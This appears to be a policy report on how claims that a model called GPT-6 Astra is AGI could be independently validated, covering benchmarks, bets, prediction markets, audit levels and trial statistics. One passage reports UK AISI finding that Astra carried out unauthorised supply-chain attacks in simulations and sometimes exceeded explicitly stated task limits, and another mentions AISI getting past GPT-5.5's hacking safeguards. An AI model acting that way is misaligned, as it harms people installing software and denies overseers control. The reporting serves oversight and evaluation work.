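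Other statements encouraged a stronger reading. In *ARC-AGI-3*, an older page about the preview version, ARC Prize said that AGI could be declared once a system "matches the learning efficiency of humans", and presented the benchmark as a way to measure that. The April post began with a similar sentence. A reader could reasonably have concluded that a model which beat people at learning these games would count as AGI. ARC Prize answers that its definition covers *any* skill a person can acquire, while the games are closed puzzles with fixed rules and goals. This is sound, but it was also true in April, when the slogans were bolder.

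The "receipt" was also weaker evidence than it looked. A failed test shows that a system lacks an ability only if the system had a fair chance to use it, and OpenAI's experiment showed that the harness kept Sol from showing part of what it could do. The April conclusion probably still holds, since even with the better settings Sol scored 38.3% in July, below the average tester's 48%. But that gap is about 10 points, compared with 35 under the standard harness. The near-zero scores that people cited as a measure of how far away AGI was partly reflected the harness.

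To its credit, ARC Prize did not treat the September result as proof that its famous test had detected AGI, although it had strong commercial reasons to do so. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The organisation also benefits from that answer, because its purpose is to build tests that AI can't pass, and it is already planning the next one.

### What other testers found

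Astra's results on other outside tests were more mixed. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, combines many tests into an Intelligence Index. According to The Next Web, Astra scored 61 on it, the same as Sol and five points behind Fable 5.1. Astra tied with two older Claude models on the firm's index of coding agents and again trailed Fable 5.1.

The separate results explain how a model can reach human level on ARC-AGI-3 while its score on a general index stays the same. Astra's rate of false answers on a test of factual knowledge fell from 92% to 51%. Its rating for long office-type projects rose by about 80 Elo points, which implies that judges would prefer its work to Sol's about 61% of the time. But it lost a similar amount on a set of tasks weighted by economic value, and it also did worse on banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. These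 results are more useful than the puzzle games for judging Astra by the OpenAI Charter's standard of "economically valuable work", and they don't support the idea of a general leap.

The index isn't neutral either, because somebody chose which tests to include and how to weight them. Soon after testing Astra, Artificial Analysis replaced the index with a version that had harder tasks and more private questions.

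METR, the nonprofit that assessed Anthropic, measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete. It pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then estimates a model's "time horizon", the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A time horizon of eight hours doesn't mean the model can do a day of anyone's job, because METR likens the human times to those of a new employee who doesn't know the project, and its tasks are tidier than real work so that a computer can mark them.

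This method is also reaching its limit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR has few tasks that long, and making more means paying experts for days of work on each. Independent researchers had the same trouble testing how well Astra answers without writing out its reasoning. Astra got nearly everything right, so *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the answer at probably 15 to 40 minutes of human work, but possibly as little as 8 minutes or as much as an hour. The researchers had earlier predicted that models would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

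Government testers have looked mainly at danger, as their mandates require. On 28 September, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that in simulations Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people will install) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* adds that in a minority of cases the model went beyond its task even when the tester had explicitly stated the limits.

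AISI's finding qualifies OpenAI's account. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and reports about half as many serious warnings in a simulation of 54,000 internal coding tasks. Both results can be correct, since a model may behave better on ordinary work and worse in one kind of security test. But someone who read only OpenAI's summary would have missed the security result. AISI's finding has little bearing on whether Astra is AGI, because a narrow hacking program could also attack software without permission.

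### What testers can see, and who can stop them publishing

ARC Prize has gone further than most testers in protecting its results from the companies it tests. Its policy gives donors no say over what it tests or when it publishes, and staff with a financial interest in a company must stay out of decisions about it. It publishes results within 30 days of a model's release. ARC Prize is funded by donations, and it welcomed five AI laboratories as donors when it announced its verification programme. It also accepts free computing credit from developers. At list prices, the twelve Astra runs cost about $359,000.

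The programme has several features of a certification system. Developers with a confirmed score may display an "ARC Prize Verified" badge, and the organisation can cancel a result and ban a company that cheats. A panel of three outside academics reviews the methods, though not each result. But ARC Prize wrote the standard, runs the tests and awards the badge. The badge also confirms only a score on ARC Prize's own puzzles.

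ARC Prize has only shallow access to the models it tests. It sends a model a grid and gets a move back, but doesn't see the training data or the model's hidden reasoning. It also couldn't have published on the day of Astra's launch unless OpenAI had given it early access.

METR had much more access to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave it the finished model, a "railfree" version, answers to a questionnaire about risk, and the model's unedited reasoning. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its report. METR (2026) disclosed these terms at the top of the report. OpenAI evidently approved some unflattering material, including a warning that the time-horizon result depended heavily on METR's own judgement calls. But readers can't know whether OpenAI asked METR to remove anything.

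Epoch AI had a similar problem when it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose who had paid for FrontierMath. METR's usual policy is to publish once a model is public and METR has an estimate it can defend, but that policy doesn't override a contract.

Government backing doesn't guarantee access either. Before the release of GPT-5.5, AISI found a way around the model's protections against use in hacking. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI couldn't properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The public therefore had to rely on OpenAI's word that the released version was fixed.

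An outside tester that only sends questions to a finished product can publish what it likes, but it can't tell whether the model was trained on similar questions. A tester that wants to examine the model's reasoning or an unrestricted version needs the developer's cooperation, and the developer can attach conditions or choose not to invite it back.

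## Expert assessments, bets and forecasting questions as judges

Experts can judge a model from public evidence without the developer's permission, but there may be little of that evidence. On the day Astra launched, Marcus complained in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that enthusiasts had received an advance look at the model and sceptics had not.

### The AGI Society's comparison

Because neither Brockman nor Huang had named a test, the AGI Society collected tests other people had proposed. Its report of 10 September 2026 compares Astra's results with proposals going back to Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to converse like a person. To pass the Lovelace Test, a machine must create something its designers can't explain from how they built it. In the Coffee Test, a robot must make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. The society also included newer measures, such as METR's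 time horizons, and some from fields far from chatbots, including Atari games, robot control and the crash rates of Waymo's driverless cars.

For Turing's test and the Lovelace Test, the society cited evidence from earlier GPT models instead of results for Astra. A new model usually keeps its predecessors' abilities, but Astra did worse than Sol on several of Artificial Analysis's tests. The society considered the published results to be evidence on several proposed dimensions of general intelligence, and noted that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on others. A missing result isn't a failure, since nobody can know how Astra would do at a task like making coffee until someone connects it to a robot.

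The society examined only public evidence, and apart from ARC Prize's games, most of the scores it listed came from OpenAI. A long list of tests also needs a rule for combining the results. Without one, readers could disagree about whether passing 12 of 20 tests made Astra generally intelligent. OpenAI and Nvidia also had no duty to accept the findings or reply to them.

Walsh doubts that any one test could replace such a list, telling Information Age that the "general" in AGI "probably means there will never be a single test". He said ARC-AGI-3 measures only how well a system adapts to new problems. Rebecca Johnson objected that the hype around Astra "moves far too quickly" from particular tests to talk of an AGI era. These are informed opinions, but a journalist chose which experts to ask.

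A survey would cover more people, but it could easily measure how they define AGI instead of what they think a system can do. If 40% of researchers said that Astra was AGI, the other 60% might agree with them about everything the model can do but use a stricter definition. The survey would have to give respondents a definition and name the system, and even then most of them would know Astra only from public results.

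### The Marcus–Brundage bet

Marcus has tried for years to make people who predict AGI commit to a test. In Marcus (2022), an article in Fortune, he described offering Elon Musk a $100,000 bet with five conditions, at least three of which an AI would have to meet to count as AGI. On 30 December 2024 he agreed on a longer list with Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI that October and later led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*. Marcus and Brundage published the terms as *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*

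They chose ten tasks and left out physical ones, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the result wouldn't depend on advances in robotics. By their count, ordinary adults can do four of the tasks, two need an expert, and four are at the limit of what the most proficient people can do. The grouping below follows the order of their list.

| Human level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters; do the same for a new novel; write engaging short biographies and obituaries without invented facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
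| Expert | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| Most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-standard books; write Oscar-standard screenplays; make Nobel-standard discoveries; turn mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check |

If AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Brundage wins. Both men agree that this would be "strong evidence" for the "general" in AGI. Ten entirely separate systems wouldn't count, but developers may adapt a system somewhat to a task.

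Brundage gave Marcus ten-to-one odds. He owes $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if he loses, and Marcus owes $2,000 to one of Brundage's choice if the tasks are done. On those terms, a bettor on Brundage's side would need a 91% chance of winning to break even (20,000 ÷ 22,000). But both men have also promised to donate their own sums whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity and some reputation.

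Forecasters were far less confident than Brundage. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, based on 54 forecasts. Metaculus is a site where people submit probabilities and build up a record of accuracy. Its forecasters mainly doubted that AI would be able to do eight of the tasks by the end of 2027. They weren't sceptical about AI in general, since they gave a 99% chance that it would be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030.

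The bet is still open. On the day of Astra's launch, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks. He called his assessment of Astra very tentative, and he is a party to the bet, so this isn't a ruling. The video-game task looks closer to being met after Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3, though the bet covers almost any new game and the ARC-AGI-3 games were small grids of coloured cells.

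The mathematical task looks even closer to being met, given Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof and the Lean code that OpenAI released in October. Marcus and Brundage have also made the task easier since they first wrote it. It now covers 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, with proofs that rely on results already in formal libraries or a short step away from them. But the AI must succeed on all 20, and a system that succeeded on 95% of such papers would pass only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

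Judges whom both men accept will decide, with broad discretion and months to do so if necessary. This is better than the Microsoft–OpenAI expert panel in one respect, because outsiders can read the tasks and the pass mark. But the published terms don't specify who the judges are or who will pay for the tests. The terms allow about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task, so using the full allowance on all ten tasks would cost about $10 million in computing alone, about 450 times the money at stake.

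The judges may not need to run every test, because they are deciding whether a task is feasible at that cost. Marcus and Brundage didn't want AI to fail merely because no company had found a task worth attempting. That is fair, but the judges could have to estimate whether a system would have succeeded at something nobody tried.

### Whether eight out of ten asks too much

Forrester argues that several of the tasks describe something closer to superintelligence than to AGI. One of Marcus's readers made the same objection in a comment on the original post, saying that few people can write a Pulitzer-standard book or make a Nobel-standard discovery.

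The bet's grouping of tasks supports them. An AI that matched ordinary adults at everything would complete four tasks, and one that matched experts in every field would complete six. To reach the eight Brundage needs, an AI would have to do at least two things that only the most proficient people can do. A system could therefore meet Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which requires the abilities of a well-educated adult, and Brundage could still lose the bet.

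That limits what a loss would mean, though the bet is still fair because Brundage accepted it. Marcus and Brundage say only that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, not that seven would show its absence. Failing ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, was supposed to rule out AGI, though passing it was not supposed to prove it. Marcus could fairly use the ten tasks in his reply to Huang to show what a testable claim looks like, but Astra's failure to complete them would not refute Huang.

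Forrester also accuses independent experts of moving the goalposts, noting that Marcus helped develop Hendrycks and colleagues' definition before he turned to the harder list of tasks. The charge is only partly fair. Marcus and Brundage published the tasks 20 months before Astra came out, so Marcus didn't invent them to exclude it. But he has endorsed two standards, and he cited the stricter one when Huang said AGI had arrived.

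Forrester's own standard is much easier to meet. Its analysts published it in August 2025, so they are unlikely to have written it to fit Astra. They define AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. Yet the first of their four stages, "competent AGI", only has to work within a specific domain under close supervision, which is hard to reconcile with "general". They say Astra barely meets the threshold for two of the three abilities and loses what it learns when a session ends. They still announced that AGI had arrived, and they invited clients to book a guidance session about it.

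### Questions settled by a test

Forecasting sites have to write down in advance what would settle a question so that they can score the forecasts. A long-running Metaculus question about "weakly general" AI uses four tests. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) says the business professor Ethan Mollick reported in February 2026 that AI had met all of them except one involving a classic Atari game. He credited GPT-4.5 with a version of the Turing test, GPT-3 with a set of puzzles about what pronouns refer to, and GPT-4 with a result on the SAT, an American college entrance exam.

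Mollick's three successes came from three different models, so they don't show that any one system is general. A question with fixed tests can stay open for years after AI is able to pass them, because nobody has run the last test and published the result. Marcus and Brundage tried to avoid this problem. The Atari game is an example of it, since a developer gains little from testing a new model on a game from the 1980s.

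Some questions use a published definition of AGI. On Manifold, a site where users bet with play money, *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* counts a system as AGI if it scores above 95% on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains. This threshold partly fixes a weakness of the total score, which can hide a failure in one domain. A system must lose fewer than five points out of 100, so it needs more than half marks in every domain, and a zero for memory storage would rule it out however well it did elsewhere. But the rule can't settle whether Astra is AGI until someone scores the model.

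The same question includes a rule that quickly became obsolete. One of the events on its list is OpenAI announcing AGI "in the manner legally relevant" to its agreement with Microsoft, which can no longer happen because the companies dropped the AGI clause in April 2026.

*When will there be an AGI for most tasks I care about?* is another Manifold question, and it has already been settled in favor of a kind of AGI. It lists some of its creator's personal tasks and was to be answered Yes once a single AI could do more than five of them without much help from clever instructions. The creator has since settled it as Yes for "before 2026", and so before Astra existed. The creator alone chose the tasks and judged the results, but took sensible precautions, such as limiting any personal stake to 50 mana and offering to publish the AI's answers on request. The verdict is probably honest, but it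 is about one person's needs, so it would be badly misleading to report that a forecasting site had ruled that AGI arrived before 2026.

### Questions settled by an announcement

The real-money markets on AGI mostly depend on what OpenAI says. On Polymarket, where people bet with cryptocurrency, one question pays out on Yes if "OpenAI or an official representative of the company" announces the creation of AGI by 31 December 2026. The main source is official information from the company, but "a consensus of credible reporting" also counts, according to the rules reproduced by Struct, a site that tracks the market. A question on Kalshi, an American exchange, runs until the end of 2029. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* gives its rule for settling the outcome as "Outcome verified from OpenAI."

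These rules are much easier to apply than the Marcus–Brundage tasks because nobody has to test a model. They also let the company making the claim decide the answer. The answer would be No if OpenAI built a system that could do all ten tasks but never called it AGI, and Yes if it called a weaker model AGI.

Prices on these markets therefore forecast what OpenAI will announce. In June 2026, ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* put the Polymarket price at 12%. In April, Kalshi's traders gave a 15% chance of an announcement before 2027 and 44% before 2030. A trader who thought OpenAI already had AGI could still have bet on No, expecting its lawyers to keep the word out of any official statement.

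Brockman's remarks in September are a hard case for the Polymarket rule, but No is the better reading of its wording, because a company's president can hold an opinion without the company announcing it. There is a reasonable argument for Yes, since Brockman is OpenAI's president, welcomed journalists to the "AGI era" at its press event, and said of AGI, "I do think we're there". But he called it a personal view, and OpenAI's written announcements didn't repeat it. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he avoided saying yes, and Huxiu considered that answer the key to the whole affair. Huang's post doesn't count under either market's rule, since he doesn't represent OpenAI.

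The clause about credible reporting makes the Polymarket question less certain. Several outlets dropped Brockman's "personally" and attributed the claim to OpenAI, so a trader holding Yes could cite their headlines as a consensus. ClearMarket notes that the rules have no tie-break if sources disagree. Under Polymarket's system, an approved proposer submits an answer, which stands unless someone challenges it. If the dispute continues, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote on it. The voters don't need to know anything about AI, and their decision determines only who gets paid.

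The 2025 version of the question left little to dispute. Struct recorded No at 99.9 cents on the dollar near the end of trading, and about 1,000 people had traded $358,000 on the question. By June, the 2026 version had attracted only 504 traders and $78,000.

Markets this small are vulnerable to people with inside knowledge. Drew reported in *When Will We Reach AGI* that companies were scrambling to stop employees from betting on confidential information, and that bets on OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly $10 million in a week. On a question about whether OpenAI will announce AGI, the best-informed trader would be someone who had seen a draft of the announcement, and that person might know nothing about whether the model qualified as AGI.

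## What independent validation would require

A market price can't show whether a model is AGI if nobody has tested the model properly. A proper test needs rules that the developer accepts before seeing the score. Brundage and colleagues proposed many such rules in January 2026, but they wrote them for claims about safety and security, so some need changing before they can be applied to AGI claims.

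### Rules to settle before the test

The validator has to publish a definition of AGI and a pass mark before testing starts. A developer that sees its scores first can choose a definition its model meets. Scientists guard against this with pre-registration, recording their questions, measurements and success criteria before they have any results. Brundage and colleagues recommend the same for audits. The developer shouldn't write the definition, because a company can gain from either verdict, as Aguilera Briones found when auditing the governance of OpenAI's Charter definition. The expert panel that OpenAI and Microsoft announced and then abandoned had no published criteria.

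The developer then has to identify one version of the system and freeze it for the length of the trial. The name "GPT-6 Astra" isn't precise enough, because OpenAI sells the model at several levels of reasoning and can change the filters and tools around it without changing the name. The validator also has to check that customers get the frozen version, which would have exposed the mismatch between the tested and released versions of Meta's Llama 4. One way to check is to compare statistical signatures of the two versions' answers, though Brundage and colleagues say the limits of this technique need more study.

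The tasks have to be new and stay secret until the trial ends. The developer should agree not to view, keep or train on them, but such an agreement is hard to police. Validators can therefore plant distinctive data, known as canaries, in the tasks and check later whether a model has learned it.

Fixing the harness in advance matters just as much. Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same puzzle games with two defensible harnesses, so a validator that waited to see both scores could pick its verdict. It can test several harnesses as long as it announces beforehand which one counts. The rules also have to limit human help during the test, because someone who writes special instructions for each task or helps the system when it gets stuck may be supplying the ability under test.

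Finally, people have to attempt the same tasks as the AI system, with the same tools and time limits. The definition of AGI being tested determines who they should be. If it refers to well-educated adults, specialists would set too high a standard and bored volunteers would set one that is too low. The results must include the people who gave up, and the graders shouldn't know which answers came from the system.

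### Access, pay and publication

Even a perfect score on secret tasks does not show how the system achieved it. The validator needs the developer's training records to see whether the model was trained on thousands of close imitations of the tasks, and a log of every run, including the failures, to see how many attempts preceded the successful one. A developer may refuse to share this material. Financial auditors treat an unjustified refusal as a reason to doubt the accounts, and Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw similar conclusions. A validator could refuse to certify an AGI claim without it.

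The testers' fee must not depend on the result. That rule alone is too weak, because a firm may be lenient with a client it hopes to keep. In other fields, an auditor's independence is questioned once a single client supplies 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. The AI industry has so few leading developers that a specialist auditor would find those limits hard to meet. Many of the people who know the technology best own shares in the companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar them from leading an audit of a company in which they hold shares, but would let them help if they disclose the holding.

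Aviation shows what can happen when a company certifies its own product. Boeing certified 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX itself, under authority delegated by the US aviation regulator. Two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of the employees who were supposed to represent the regulator's interests reported "undue pressure" from management.

The validator has to publish its report whether the system passes or fails. The contract can let the developer correct errors and remove trade secrets, but not stop publication or choose the date. Announcing each trial before it begins would also help, because readers would notice if a report never appeared.

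A developer that disagrees with the draft should be able to respond in writing, and unresolved disputes should go to arbitration. Brundage and colleagues designed this procedure for the audited company. Critics would also need a way to challenge an AGI certificate, since the developer has no reason to appeal one granted by mistake.

The certificate should also name the model version, settings and harness it covers, and lapse when any of them changes materially. Nobody has yet agreed how large a change has to be to count as material. A one-word edit to the model's standing instructions probably shouldn't cancel a certificate, but a new round of training should. Expiry affects only the product on sale, so if Astra met a definition in September 2026, that remains true after OpenAI replaces it.

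### The four AI Assurance Levels

Audits of the same company can differ greatly in depth, and a reader who sees only the word "audited" can't tell how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues therefore proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs), a scale based on how much auditors can see and how much they have to take on trust. The cost figures below are rough estimates by Brundage and colleagues.

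| Level | Length and cost | What auditors can see | What they still assume | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one model, its written reasoning, some internal documents | That the company's statements are largely true | Achievable |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Parts of the model's internals, samples of logs and training data, decision records, staff | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
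| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Everything inside all models, all training data, any process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | That nobody has found an unknown way to cheat | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

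Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice because most outside evaluators at the end of 2025 had only an ordinary customer's access. A few got more, under confidential contracts and usually for a single model at one point in time. They consider METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage to be among the first assessments to reach AAL-1. METR's later work on GPT-5.6 Sol, for which it had unusually deep access, also resembles AAL-1.

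At AAL-3 and above, auditors have to show that the company has left nothing out, which is much harder than checking what it hands over. An employee could switch off a safety feature in seconds, or carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick. To rule this out, auditors would need to account for the company's computing power and watch its systems continuously. The evidence they need is often the information a rival would most like to steal.

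Cryptography might ease that conflict. With a zero-knowledge proof, a company can prove a statement about its private data without revealing the data. The method still takes too much computation to use at scale. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested related software that protects both the model and the test questions, but only on small systems that no customer uses.

The scale fits AGI claims imperfectly because a safety auditor worries that a company is hiding an ability or an entire dangerous model. A developer that says it has built AGI wants its model to look as capable as possible, so the main risk is exaggeration. A secret second model would matter greatly for safety, but it wouldn't make a claim about Astra less true.

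AAL-2 looks like a sensible minimum for auditing AGI claims. AAL-1 auditors rely on the company's word about how it trained the model, so they could miss training practices that might make a high score misleading. AAL-2 auditors can repeat some of the company's own tests, inspect part of the training data and detect cherry-picked results. A company determined to deceive them could still succeed, but the technical obstacles to AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't a good reason to leave AGI claims unexamined.

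### A trial with numbers

If a definition of AGI requires a system to do acceptable desk work at least 90% of the time in each of ten domains, such as bookkeeping and contract review, a validator would have to determine how many tasks are needed to test it.

If the system's true success rate in a domain were exactly 90%, its chance of completing 29 independent tasks without a failure would be:

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

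A system that is 90% reliable in a domain has just under a 5% chance of completing 29 independent tasks without a failure. If a system does complete all 29, the validator can therefore say with 95% confidence that it is at least 90% reliable in that domain. Completing 28 isn't quite enough, because 0.9²⁸ is about 0.052. Testing ten domains this way takes 290 tasks.

A rule that allows no failures is cheap but harsh. A system that succeeds 99% of the time in every domain would get through all 290 tasks only about 5% of the time (0.99²⁹⁰). If the validator allows one failure per domain, the number of tasks, n, must satisfy:

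0.9ⁿ + n × 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

The smallest n that works is 46, so ten domains take 460 tasks.

| Failures allowed per domain | Tasks per domain | Tasks in all | Chance that a 99% reliable system passes all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 290 | 5% |
| 1 | 46 | 460 | 45% |
| 2 | 61 | 610 | 79% |

The validator has to choose the number of tasks and allowed failures in advance. If it plans for 29 tasks with no failures, then extends the test to 46 after seeing one, a system that is only 90% reliable has about a 7% chance of passing the domain instead of 5%. Retakes raise the chance further. Given ten attempts at the 29-task test, with new tasks each time, the same system would pass at least once about 38% of the time, and a certificate that didn't mention the other attempts would be badly misleading.

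The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent. Twenty-nine invoices in the same format are closer to one task than to 29, because a system that can handle one can probably handle them all. The calculation also assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the work, which requires someone to define what bookkeeping includes. Adding more tasks doesn't fix a badly chosen sample, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want.

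Marking errors can also inflate the result. If a system succeeds 85% of the time and the markers overlook a third of its failures, it will appear to succeed 90% of the time. The count also gives a misspelled name the same weight as a deleted set of accounts. And because each task stands alone, 460 successes wouldn't show that the system can learn from one job to the next. GPT-5's inability to do this kept its memory score at zero under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition.

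A 90% pass mark also doesn't show how the system compares with people. If qualified bookkeepers produce acceptable work only 80% of the time, a system at 85% outperforms them but still misses the mark. A direct comparison requires many more tasks. Under the usual statistical conventions, distinguishing a system at 90% from people at 85% takes roughly 700 attempts on each side, in every domain.

### Quantum computers, mathematics prizes and company accounts

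Quantum computing companies also make claims that outsiders can't easily check, promising machines that will solve problems ordinary computers can't. In 2024, DARPA, the US military's research agency, started its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative to find out whether any approach could produce an industrially useful machine by 2033, meaning one whose computational value exceeds its cost.

Companies first receive up to $1 million to describe a plausible machine. They can then receive up to $15 million to produce a research plan, identify its risks and specify the prototypes that would reduce them. In the final stage, worth up to $300 million per company, the government examines whether the machine can be built and will work as intended. Six companies, including IBM and Microsoft, were in that stage in October 2026. All of them could succeed, or none, because the programme isn't a competition.

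An AGI validator could copy DARPA's staged access and public funding, so no company would pay its own examiner. DARPA also limits how long its programme managers serve, partly to keep them objective, according to Quantum Computing Report. But DARPA is judging plans for a future machine, while an AGI validator would judge an existing system. DARPA also finances the companies it examines, and it reports its findings to the rest of the government, not to the public.

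That secrecy has already caused confusion. PostQuantum's *DARPA's Most Rigorous Quantum Evaluation Is Led by Its Least Proven Contenders* pointed out that when only Microsoft and PsiQuantum had reached the final stage, neither had publicly shown a logical qubit, the error-corrected unit such a machine needs, on the hardware under evaluation. Quantinuum, which had some of the strongest public results, was a stage behind. This was partly because Microsoft and PsiQuantum had entered through an earlier pilot, as DARPA's *Stage B Selection* shows. They may also have had impressive private results, but outsiders can't tell. Outsiders would have the same problem with an AGI certificate if the reasons for it were secret.

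The Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, awards the Millennium Prizes for solving seven famous problems. Under its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), nobody can submit a solution directly to the institute. The solver must publish it in a respected refereed outlet, and it must then survive at least two years of examination and win general acceptance among mathematicians. The institute may appoint a committee to examine the solution in detail only after these conditions are met. The committee must have at least three members, including at least two experts in the area.

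These rules separate the claimant from the evaluation and give critics time to find mistakes. In November 2026 a formally verified proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems. Two weeks later, the Clay Mathematics Institute celebrated the announcement in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) but did not award the prize. The institute said its principles concern both correctness and the acceptance that comes from understanding, and that "the unhurried nature of the evaluation process remains valuable". Under its rules, it cannot award the prize before late 2028.

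A two-year wait would work poorly for AGI claims. If one had begun when OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024, it would have ended three months after Astra came out. The institute also gives no reasons for its decisions, allows no appeal and keeps its deliberations private for 50 years. Mathematicians can tolerate this because they can read the proof and judge it themselves. Outsiders couldn't check an AGI verdict that way if it were based on private training records.

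Financial auditing comes closest to what an AGI validator would have to do. A company prepares its own accounts, and an outside firm examines confidential records and publishes an opinion on whether the accounts are fair. Investors rely on the opinion without seeing the records. Brundage and colleagues compare a developer's system card to the accounts. Their comparison suggests a useful division of labour for AGI, in which the developer would state its claim and evidence and the auditor would judge whether they are sound.

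Auditors are usually paid by the companies they examine. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, it was paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen risked losing both fees if it upset Enron, and its consulting meant it could end up auditing work it had helped design. An AI firm that built a developer's harness and then certified the score would face the same conflict.

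After Enron, Congress restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to companies they audited, and created a board to inspect the auditors. Its inspectors have repeatedly found auditors following checklists mechanically and risking missing serious problems. The scandal at the German payments company Wirecard showed that dependence on large clients could still distort auditors' judgement. Auditors promise only reasonable assurance, but much of the public thinks a clean audit means there is no fraud. People would misunderstand "certified AGI" in a similar way, because they would read their own definition into it.

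Unlike AGI validators, accountants also agree on most of what they are measuring. For example, two auditors may disagree about the value of a loan while agreeing on what counts as a loan.

Brundage and colleagues list other ways to pay auditors, including insurers, pools of money run by regulators and a levy on the industry. They find little evidence on which works best. Insurers are attractive funders of safety audits because they lose money when they misjudge a risk. But they would lose nothing if someone wrongly called a safe model AGI, so a levy or an independent fund makes more sense for AGI claims.

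### Trade secrets, cost, speed and staff

Developers will object that the records a validator needs are worth stealing. Companies already share valuable secrets during mergers, using "clean teams" whose members can see a rival's secrets but take no part in decisions where those secrets would give an advantage. AI auditors could work on the developer's premises and divide the sensitive material among themselves. METR read the unredacted version of one of Anthropic's safety documents and told the public whether the company's redactions were reasonable. A review like this tells readers whether the company is using secrecy as an excuse, though it doesn't let them check the evidence themselves.

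The cost is small for the companies most likely to claim AGI. At list prices, ARC Prize's twelve runs of Astra cost about as much as an AAL-1 audit. The human comparison would add $414,000 in wages if three professionals attempted each of 460 tasks, at four hours a task and $75 an hour. That is trivial for a company that investors valued at $852 billion, but not for a start-up. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that assurance too expensive for small firms would leave gaps in the market. This warning applies more to safety audits than to AGI claims, since a small developer can sell a good product without claiming it is AGI.

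Speed is a more serious problem. ARC Prize listed a score for GPT-6.2 eleven weeks after OpenAI launched Astra, and an AAL-2 audit takes months. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing slow-changing things, such as a company's governance, once or twice a year, and events such as a new release or a serious incident when they happen. For what changes fastest, such as a system's settings, they suggest continuous automated checks. The manager of DARPA's quantum programme promised to do its final-stage evaluations "without slowing the companies down", according to Data Center Dynamics' *DARPA announces 15 companies selected for first phase*. Even a late verdict on AGI would be useful, because people who want to know whether it arrived in September 2026 will still want to know in 2027, though buyers may not care about an older model by then.

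Qualified testers are scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of leading AI systems. METR had between 21 and 50 staff. Brundage and colleagues propose training academics, accrediting auditors and letting a lead auditor hire specialists. An AGI trial would need fewer AI experts than a safety audit, because bookkeepers and lawyers can write and grade tasks in their own fields. It would still need people who can read training records, who are the people developers pay most.

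Testers may also fear being sued if a bad verdict hurts a company's share price, a real danger just before a stock market listing. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow recognised practice, as long as injured customers would still have someone to sue.

### Pilots by late 2026

Brundage founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote outside audits, so that AI companies don't "grade their own homework", as Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) put it. The institute raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder. Brundage said these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability, but an institute that promotes independence will have to be careful with their money. Brundage wrote in *The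 Launch of AVERI* that the institute isn't trying to become the industry's auditor, though it plans pilot audits to show that outside audits can work.

Chief executives of leading AI companies have since committed to hosting embedded assessors, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published by the research group GovAI in September 2026. These assessors are outsiders with access to systems, staff and documents much like an employee's. GovAI urges companies to start now and wants the assessors to publish detailed reports at least every quarter. But even when assessors have deep access, readers may not be able to check their findings, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment showed.

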